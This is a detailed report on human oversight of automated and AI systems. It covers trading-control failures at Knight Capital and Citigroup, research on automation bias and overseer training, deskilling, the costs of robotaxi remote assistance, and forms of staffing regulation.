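The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found that all ten had adequate limits on orders, but some had compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to challenge traders effectively. In some cases, a few people had to deal with a large volume of market-abuse alerts. The FCA gave no figures, so other firms can't tell what workload it considers too high. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to secure improvements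 at two of the ten.

### The American exam

The United States also tests individuals. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, requires people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise or direct that work day to day. Since January 30, 2017, they have had to pass the Series 57 exam, according to the National Law Review. The rule covers algorithms that trade shares and some related securities, but not systems that only pass whole orders to a market.

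According to the National Law Review, the exam covers basic obligations under securities regulation, and those who pass must take continuing education. FINRA wants each firm to register at least one person who understands both the trading strategy and the technology that carries it out, according to Mondaq. But an exam on regulation can't show whether someone understands the technology, or would recognize a faulty algorithm and stop it in time.

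The exam requirement also leaves out some of the people involved. Traders and their direct supervisors already had to register before FINRA extended the rule to designers. An employee who only watches for alerts on a risk desk, or a technician who installs finished code, may not belong to any of these groups. The EU's approach covers more of these jobs, but it lets each firm judge its own staff's skills, whereas everyone who takes FINRA's exam must meet the same standard.

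American brokers must also have controls that prevent erroneous orders, under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the firm had one of the costliest software failures in trading history.

### Knight Capital's missed server

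Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers in a system that sent orders to market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), no second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

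When the market opened on August 1, the old program began sending orders and kept sending them after it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone assigned to read them would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But that person would also have needed to know that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers, and the word "disabled" may have sounded reassuring.

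Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. It had no connection to the system sending the orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop could have acted before anyone had time to read the screen.

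Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

A second technician would probably have prevented this, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have. The experiments on pairs found that second checkers are sometimes less careful than people working alone, but comparing the files on eight servers is easy and has a clear answer. A short program could also do it. More people watching the screen that morning would have made little difference, because senior staff had already seen the positions. They needed a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

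The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle its first case under the 2010 rule.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked the field that normally shows an order's value. Because a data feed was missing, the field showed minus 58 million, and the trader took this for the expected figure.

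A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the whole list. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed that the rest was worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

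The bank had reason to know that its warnings were weak. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors found in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. After a smaller error that November, a trader on the same desk reported seeing such pop-ups frequently because of problems with market data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
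| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own orders hands over to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 08:56 | The trader sends the order, and the covering desk receives 284 alerts within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10 | The trader cancels the order, after selling $1.4 billion of shares |
| 09:31 | An independent risk team emails the covering desk |

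The covering desk normally monitored orders from outside clients. While the alerts were on its screen, its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The independent risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email, got no answer and followed up four hours later. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid about £62 million in fines to the two regulators.

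If the usual monitoring staff had been at work, they might have phoned the trader within a minute or two. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so canceling the order at 08:59 could have prevented about four fifths of the sales. But a broad European share index fell about 4 percent within five minutes, so even a quick call might have come too late to prevent much of the fall.

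Practice with these alerts would probably have helped the covering staff more than extra colleagues. One person reading all 284 alerts at five seconds each would have needed 24 minutes, and the order was live for only 14. But the screen showed that the alerts all came from one trader, so someone familiar with the screen could have seen the pattern at a glance. Adding people to the independent risk team would have made little difference while its software was hiding nearly all the alerts.

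A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire erroneous order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but the London desk added its own, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

Staff also have to maintain automatic limits. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error, in which the 5 percent setting would have suspended more of the orders. Traders using another Citigroup system didn't know they needed approval to change a limit on trade size. They changed it without approval about 985 times in 14 months, and raised it in 31 of those changes. Staff can review limits and approve changes during ordinary office hours, so this work needs far fewer people than watching for alarms whenever the firm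 is trading.

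## Training overseers and keeping their skills

A radiologist who checks AI reports on brain scans must know what a bleed looks like and where the software tends to fail, for example on images blurred by a patient's movement. They must also be able to operate the controls that correct a report, and be willing and authorized to overrule the software even if a correction holds up other patients. Formal requirements often cover only part of this. The exam for American designers of trading algorithms, for instance, tests only knowledge of regulations.

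In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) developed the four conditions for effective oversight described at the start: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Knowledge of the subject and of the system's failures gives overseers epistemic access, while working controls and real authority give them causal power. Self-control includes staying attentive, and fitting intentions include willingness. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could help with all four, but only the deployer can grant authority, and the deployer can also undermine it. They warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let a doubtful output stand because they aren't sure they could justify changing it.

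People can also know the right answer and not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that 20 radiology residents in a simulation changed a patient's management to follow wrong AI advice in 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly. More teaching about breast cancer would not have helped in those cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A deployer can fix that by making outputs as easy to correct as to approve.

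In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people can provide the oversight that such policies require. He surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Green concludes that requiring human oversight can make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

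The evidence is less bleak for some kinds of work. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Judges have an unusually hard task because nobody can check on the day whether a defendant will reoffend. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that most of the studies it found showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, used predictions of this kind. An overseer who has to say whether a bus's lights are flashing can check by looking.

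### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated aid. Those who had experienced its rare failures in training checked it more carefully afterwards, though not always carefully enough.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then examined how far that lesson applies to other failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

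In the 100-minute test that followed, 80 percent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had seen it miss faults before. By the second fault that the aid missed, the two groups did about equally well. The students who had only been warned had by then learned the same lesson, but most had overlooked a fault first, which in a real plant might cause an accident.

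Practice with missed alarms did not teach people to question bad advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. A course therefore has to include failures of each function that the overseer relies on.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, provides some evidence on how long the benefit lasts. Of 88 engineering students given a similar task, half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

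Almost all of that difference came from the students who worked for half an hour, where the figures were 0 of 22 and 6 of 22. Among those who worked for two hours, they were 2 of 22 and 3 of 22. With numbers this small, the narrowing may be chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that one failure still protected people from bad advice two hours later. The failure did lead them to check more over the two hours, when they looked at 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others.

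Less evidence supports general instruction about AI. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those offered unaltered advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 percent, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The errors misled physicians even though they had taken the course. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

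Experiments on spotting AI-generated faces have compared trained and untrained people. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers about five minutes of training on telltale flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, with feedback on ten practice faces. They tested these volunteers immediately afterwards and compared them with separate, untrained groups. Among ordinary participants, the trained group identified 51 percent of the fake faces and the untrained group 31 percent. But the trained group also called about half of the real faces fake, so they did no better than guessing overall.

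Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, identified 64 percent with training and 41 percent without. Trained super-recognizers were the only group to beat chance. For this task, a deployer would need to select people as well as train them.

Other results with faces are weaker. In an experiment with 184 people, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* found that a short course left trainees 2.79 percentage points more accurate than a control group. They became better at recognizing fake faces but worse at recognizing real ones. Gray and colleagues also cite a study by Bray and others in which none of three training methods led to a statistically significant improvement. Training that relies on visible flaws may also become outdated as face-generating software improves.

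Practice with failures clearly reduced some errors, but the benefits were specific to one kind of failure. The Berlin and face experiments also tested people within hours of training, so they don't show what an overseer will remember six months later. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is too pessimistic if it discourages deployers from training people at all.

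### Experts and non-experts

Experience in the subject protects people from some bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study in which nine people read brain scans with and without false AI alarms.

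| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms did not affect the most experienced readers of brain scans, but wrong suggestions misled very experienced mammogram readers more than half the time. The danger is probably smaller in practice than in the mammogram experiment, because 12 of the experiment's 40 test suggestions were wrong and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

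Familiarity with the task may matter as much as expertise in reducing automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies*, the studies that gave domain experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker automation bias or none. Several studies that found stronger bias used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to hurry. Deployers should therefore be wary of assuming that their staff will do as badly as the people in such experiments.

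Some evidence also weighs against relying on experts. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that their automation had not flagged. The judges whose overrides Green criticizes were also experts. An expert's knowledge may not help much when the machine is better at the task. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians apparently could not tell when to accept its advice, though the trial did not test this explanation.

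*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Cadets followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. But they did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. The cadets' lower error rate may come from training, selection, or taking the task more seriously.

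These studies compare people with more and less experience of a subject. A deployer choosing between a radiologist and a cheaper employee trained to spot the software's errors needs a study that compares the two on the same outputs. Until it has one, it can reasonably use experts where checking a decision requires subject knowledge, as with a diagnosis, and trained non-experts where the right answer is obvious.

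Even an expert can't discover every weakness of a system from individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a system's overall accuracy. Someone has to measure it and tell them, preferably before they start work.

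### When the machine does the routine work

Overseers may get worse at a task when a machine usually does it. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to deteriorate. The overseer then has to take over in the cases the machine can't handle, with less recent practice than before.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described by Sánchez, examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

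A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments missed, and detection may have been falling already or varied with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI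 and was 36.3 percent afterwards. However, the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after the AI were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Most overseers are more like the Polish doctors, since they work with AI every day and have to manage without it at short notice.

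The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. And because the AI didn't help those doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it.

New recruits risk never acquiring the skill at all. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practiced with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17 percent worse in exams taken without it. A deployer that automates the simple cases may therefore have competent, experienced overseers for years but struggle to replace them when they leave.

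### Manual practice, simulators and retesting

To keep their skills, overseers can do the work without AI from time to time, but this can harm the people the AI is meant to help. In one randomized trial cited by Sánchez, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a clinic with the same results switched the AI off for one patient in ten, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The clinic would have to weigh the missed adenomas against a loss of skill that it can't yet estimate well.

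Overseers can also practice without switching the machine off, by recording their own judgment before they see its output. Sterz and colleagues discuss this as a way to keep the output from swaying people. It would probably also help preserve skill, and it would give the deployer a running record of how well each person does alone. But it gives up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

Another possibility is to automate less. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that took over different amounts of the work. People had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated one.

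Simulators let people practice handling rare failures without endangering anyone. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends simulation and training on common errors for radiologists, but this is expert opinion, not a test of the method. The Berlin experiments are better evidence that simulated failures change behavior, but they measured it in the same simulator, so they don't show that the benefit carries over to a real control room.

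Periodic retesting can show whether these measures are working. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without AI, but acknowledges that researchers still have to validate the idea. Waymo recertifies its remote assistants every six months. The right interval isn't known. If the Polish decline was real, it appeared within three months, so an annual test could miss a similar decline for most of a year.

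Records of ordinary work are a poor substitute for a test. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unassisted procedures each in the later period, so the margin of error for any one doctor's rate was about 14 percentage points. A clinic could not have told from those records which doctors had declined by six points. Planted test cases are more informative, partly because every candidate sees the same ones.

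### What a qualification test should measure

Training hours are easy to count but are a poor measure of competence. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice despite 20 hours of training, and the Uber driver in Tempe had at least three weeks of training before the crash. Deployers should instead test whether people catch and correct realistic failures of the system they will oversee.

The test also has to include correct outputs and count how many of them a candidate overrules. Suppose the machine got 10 of the test's 100 decisions wrong. One candidate overrules all 10 but also 30 correct decisions, and another overrules 7 wrong decisions and 2 correct ones.

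| | Machine's errors left standing | Correct decisions overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First candidate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Second candidate | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A test that counted only the errors caught would rank the first candidate higher, even though that person makes the results three times as bad as the machine's would be alone. Where a missed error could kill someone and a needless stop only causes a delay, the deployer should count missed errors more heavily than needless stops.

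The failures in the test should include missed alarms as well as wrong advice. Some should be kinds the course did not cover, because candidates may otherwise pass by remembering the examples. Candidates should also have to make the correction themselves, on the real controls and in the time the job allows. Certifying people for specific tasks, as California requires for remote assistants, makes it easier to choose relevant cases.

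Willingness to overrule is harder to test, because an exam carries no penalty for stopping the machine. A drill can test it more realistically. For example, a trading firm could stage a fault on a simulated trading desk that is making money, have a senior trader object to the shutdown, and see whether the employee still shuts it down. If employees hesitate because they expect trouble from their managers, the firm needs to change its managers' behavior as well as its training.

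Passing the test shows that someone can catch failures when they expect them, so the deployer still needs to insert unannounced test cases during ordinary shifts to find out whether they catch failures in routine work. The deployer should also look at how many people pass. Green argues that agencies should have evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. If most candidates fail after good training, the deployer has evidence that oversight doesn't work, and should redesign the job or stop using the system for those decisions.

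## What overseers cost and how cost changes staffing

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and training. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for about 2,086 hours a year. If 294 of those hours go to leave and sickness and 40 to training, 1,752 remain, so covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes five people.

Trucking People (2026), a staffing firm, advertised remote assistance jobs in Austin at $24 to $25 an hour. Aurora advertised similar work at $26 to $34, and a job with its test fleet that also includes tracing the causes of software faults at $31 to $38 (*Remote Assist Specialist*, 2026). The lowest rate is close to the $24.20 an hour that the median American dispatcher earned in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-5032.00*.

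Employing an overseer costs more than the wage. In June 2026, private American employers spent an average of $54.00 per hour worked on full-time staff, of which $36.97 was wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that ratio, an overseer paid $30 an hour costs the employer about $44 per hour worked. That figure includes paid leave, so adding leave separately would count it twice.

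The table assumes one supervisor for every ten overseers, at the $33.41 median wage for office supervisors in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-1011.00*, plus benefits. The equipment figure is a guess.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 8,760 hours on duty | $384,000 |
| 40 hours of training for each of five employees | $9,000 |
| A tenth of a supervisor's post | $43,000 |
| Workstation, software and floor space | $15,000 |
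| Total | About $450,000, or $51 an hour |

At Trucking People's rates, the same post would cost about $380,000 a year, and at Aurora's rates for test work about $510,000. These estimates leave out recruitment, overtime and extra pay for nights. Overlapping shifts can also raise the cost. McNamara told Markey that Waymo's agents work shifts such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. Three of these nine-hour shifts cover a day, so if Waymo pays for meal breaks, it pays for 27 hours to cover 24.

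### Cost per machine-hour

Sharing an overseer among several machines saves a lot of money for the first few machines added, but very little for each one after that. The table gives the hourly cost of supervising one machine, at a round $30 for labor and at the full $51.

| Machines per overseer | At $30 an hour | At $51 an hour | Saved since the row above, at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $51.00 | |
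| 3 | $10.00 | $17.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $5.10 | $7.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $2.55 | $1.50 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $1.19 | $0.80 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $0.51 | $0.40 |

Assigning ten machines to each supervisor achieves nine tenths of the possible saving on supervision. Even with four aircraft per supervisor, the limit that a consultant took from NASA's drone research, an operator would save three quarters of the cost of supervising each aircraft separately. The same consultant told Aerospace America that the ratio is key to "controlling pilot costs".

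Several rows of the table match real fleets. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to an industry newsletter that Human Progress republished. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had 20 vehicles per operator by early 2025 and wanted 30 by the end of that year. If an operator costs $30 an hour, going from 3 vehicles to 20 saves $8.50 per vehicle-hour, and going from 20 to 30 saves another 50 cents.

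Those 50 cents still matter to a large company. Pony.ai plans to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. It would need 150 operators on duty if each handled 20 vehicles, and 100 if each handled 30. If each post takes five people to staff, the difference is about 250 jobs. According to Longport, the company's finance chief, Wang Haojun, described the remote assistance ratio and the size of the operation as the two keys to operating at scale.

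Staffing 70 posts at the full American rate would cost Waymo about $600,000 a week, or about $1.50 for each of the 400,000 weekly rides it reported in February 2026. A separate overseer for each of the roughly 1,600 cars driving at a typical moment would cost about $34 a ride, more than many passengers would pay for the whole trip.

If Waymo cut the 70 posts to 30, it would save another 87 cents a ride, or $18 million a year, but it would have fewer people free to handle a surge in requests. If ordinary requests kept 20 people busy, this 57 percent cut in staff would reduce the number free by 80 percent, from 50 to 10.

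### When another overseer is worth the money

In the earlier example of six overseers serving 300 vehicles, each additional overseer costs $51 an hour. Dividing that by the vehicle-hours of waiting the overseer saves each hour gives the cost of avoiding one vehicle-hour of waiting.

| Overseer added | Waiting avoided each hour, all vehicles together | Cost of avoiding one vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|
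| Seventh | 128 minutes | $24 |
| Eighth | 32 minutes | $96 |
| Ninth | 11 minutes | $286 |

Suppose the company loses $30 in fares for every hour a car stands waiting. It should hire the seventh overseer but not the eighth. If the waiting car also blocks a lane and costs other road users $100 an hour, the total cost is $130 an hour, and the eighth is worth hiring too. But the company stops at seven because it doesn't bear the other $100.

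This calculation counts every minute of waiting as equally harmful, so a city worried about blocked fire engines might reasonably want the ninth overseer.

Overseers may also prevent rare disasters. If a serious crash costs $10 million, an extra post at $450,000 a year pays for itself by preventing one crash every 22 years. A fleet the size of Waymo's in February would drive about 4.6 billion miles in that time. A company could not detect such a small effect in its own crash record, so it would have to estimate the benefit from waiting times and planted test cases.

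### Why a company may hire too few

Emergency crews bear some of the costs of driverless fleets. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who was riding home late at night when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. If a company doesn't pay for the fire crew's time, it has little financial reason to hire people who might make such visits unnecessary, though the visits don't show that it is short of staff.

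Customers also can't reward good oversight that they can't see. Passengers know the price of a ride and how long the car took to arrive, but not how many assistants were on duty or how carefully they watched the screen. Companies keep their request rates secret, as Senator Markey's office found, so a company with many assistants in reserve has trouble proving it. That company also has to charge more than a thinly staffed rival or accept a lower profit.

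Managers may misjudge a cut as well, because the saving is certain and immediate, while the harm is uncertain and may come later. Suppose removing one post raises the yearly chance of a $20 million accident from 1 to 5 percent. The cut saves $450,000 but adds $800,000 to the expected cost of accidents. Yet 95 years in 100 would pass without an accident, and the manager would appear to have saved money safely. After Uber merged two jobs to run more test cars, about five months passed before the fatal crash in Tempe.

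### Liability, insurance and reputation

Liability gives companies a reason to hire more overseers. The company in the example would hire the eighth overseer if a court made it pay the $100 an hour that its waiting cars cost other people. In practice, one injured pedestrian can sue much more easily than a thousand drivers who each lost five minutes. A start-up with $50 million in assets also has little financial reason to guard against a $200 million claim that it could never pay.

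Insurers can strengthen the incentive to staff adequately by inspecting control rooms and charging more for understaffed ones. Charging every fleet the same rate weakens that incentive, because the insurer then pays for accidents the company could have prevented. Regulators can also impose fines. Citigroup's fines for its 2022 trading error exceeded its losses on the trades.

The penalty can also be the loss of the whole business. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a person under its wheels in San Francisco. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and started to pull over. California withdrew Cruise's permit before the end of the month. Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the company's remote assistants saw.

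Cruise had 400 cars and one assistant for every 15 to 20 of them, so it could have doubled its remote staff for about $9 million to $12 million a year at the costs above. There is no evidence that this would have saved its permit, though it would have been cheap if it had. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding important details about the crash, so other companies may have learned to be more candid with regulators without concluding that they needed more assistants.

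### Cruise's staff in 2023

A few weeks after the crash, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. DSHR's Blog (2023), which quotes the report, estimated the cost of staff and equipment at $306 per car per day. The estimate assumed a wage of $18 an hour, but the blog doubted that Cruise could hire anyone at that rate. Cruise said that assistants were helping a car for 2 to 4 percent of its time on the road, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

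The figure of 1.5 workers per car covered the whole operations staff, so it does not mean that a person was driving each car from a desk. If each remote assistant post took five employees to fill, Cruise employed one assistant for every three or four cars, or roughly a fifth of the 1.5 workers per car. The rest presumably did jobs such as cleaning, charging and retrieving cars.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that it was useful to have people review some situations. He was defending the company at the time, but the arithmetic supports his claim about cost. If Cruise's assistants earned $30 an hour, they would have cost $1.50 to $2 per car-hour, so doubling the number of cars per assistant would have saved at most $1 per car-hour. Cruise could have saved more by reducing the other four fifths of its staff.

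Cruise may also have had little room to double the number of cars per assistant. Twenty cars that each need help 4 percent of the time keep an assistant busy for 80 percent of a shift. Fifteen cars that each need help 2 percent of the time take up only 30 percent, so the assistant could probably take on more. Cruise's published ranges are too wide to tell which case was closer to the truth.

### Cheaper overseers

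A company can also cut costs by paying less for each overseer. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where it hires them through vendors, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies using overseas staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has not said what it pays in the Philippines or the United States. If a vendor charged $15 an hour, running 35 posts in the Philippines would save about $11 million a year compared with the full American cost.

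Waymo would have to eliminate about 25 American posts to save the same amount. Moving the work overseas keeps those posts filled, and at $15 an hour a company could hire three overseers for what one American costs. Outsourcing could therefore increase staffing if the company spends some of the saving on extra overseers.

Waymo may have reasons besides cost for using overseas staff. McNamara attributes the mix of local and international staff to the need for round-the-clock service around the world, and doesn't mention wages. Night in California is afternoon and evening in Manila, so agents there can cover American nights without working night shifts.

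Waymo supervises its vendors' work directly, which adds to the cost of using them. A vendor paid per answer has more reason to hurry its agents than one paid per hour. Using vendors has also drawn political scrutiny, with Markey asking NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations.

Companies can also share overseers across their business lines. Pony.ai plans to use the same remote assistance for its robotaxis and light trucks and expects this to reduce costs, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. A shared pool needs less spare capacity if taxis and trucks are busy at different hours. But Pony.ai intends to run both in the same regions, so a storm could make them all need help at once.

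### Better automation or too few people

Companies reply that they need fewer overseers because their machines have improved. McNamara says that Waymo's cars request help much less often per mile than they used to, that the company expects this to continue, and that staffing "will change accordingly". If a fleet doubles its mileage while requests per mile fall by half, the same 70 people can do the work as well as before, even though each covers twice as many cars.

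Growth can also make cars need help more often. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. The national average rate of help requests could fall even while cars in a new city need help constantly. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could publish the figures with that breakdown.

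Another, less welcome explanation for a drop in requests for help is that engineers have set the car to act when it is less certain, much as a social network can shrink its review queue by changing a threshold. Outsiders could distinguish the three cases if a company published the same measurements before and after each change in staffing.

| Measurement | Machines improved | Company understaffed | Machines ask less but are no better |
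|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Fall | Stay about the same | Fall |
| Longest waits for an answer | Stay short | Grow | Stay short |
| Mistakes when the machine doesn't ask | Stay the same or fall | Stay about the same | Rise |

Companies already have the data for the first two rows. For the third, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the difficult decisions that cars made without human input. Checking 1,000 of them at a minute each would take about 17 hours and cost about $850 at $51 an hour.

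## Whether regulators should set minimum staffing

A company that employs too few overseers saves money while other people bear part of the risk, which gives regulators a reason to intervene. They can set the number of overseers, specify qualifications for each one, impose a general duty to employ competent people, or make companies publish their staffing levels. They can also use performance-based staffing, in which a company proposes a staffing level and must prove in tests that the level is adequate.

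### Five forms of rule

| Rule | Example | What an inspector can check | How a firm could comply but oversee badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | One small drone per pilot in the US, unless the FAA grants a waiver | How many people are on duty and how many machines are running | Fill the seats with tired or untrained people who may not stop anything |
| Individual qualifications | Engineers or certified technicians for driverless vehicles in Germany | Each person's certificates | Give one qualified person far too much work |
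| General duty of competence | "Sufficient" staff under the EU's trading rules, RTS 6 | Staffing plans, training records and interviews | Write a convincing plan and ignore it on busy days |
| Disclosure | Moderators per language under the Digital Services Act | Whether published figures match the payroll | Publish a headcount that hides the workload |
| Performance-based staffing | Simulator tests for a nuclear control room | The test's design and results, or a repeat of the test | Rehearse the scenarios, send the best crew, or change the machine afterwards |

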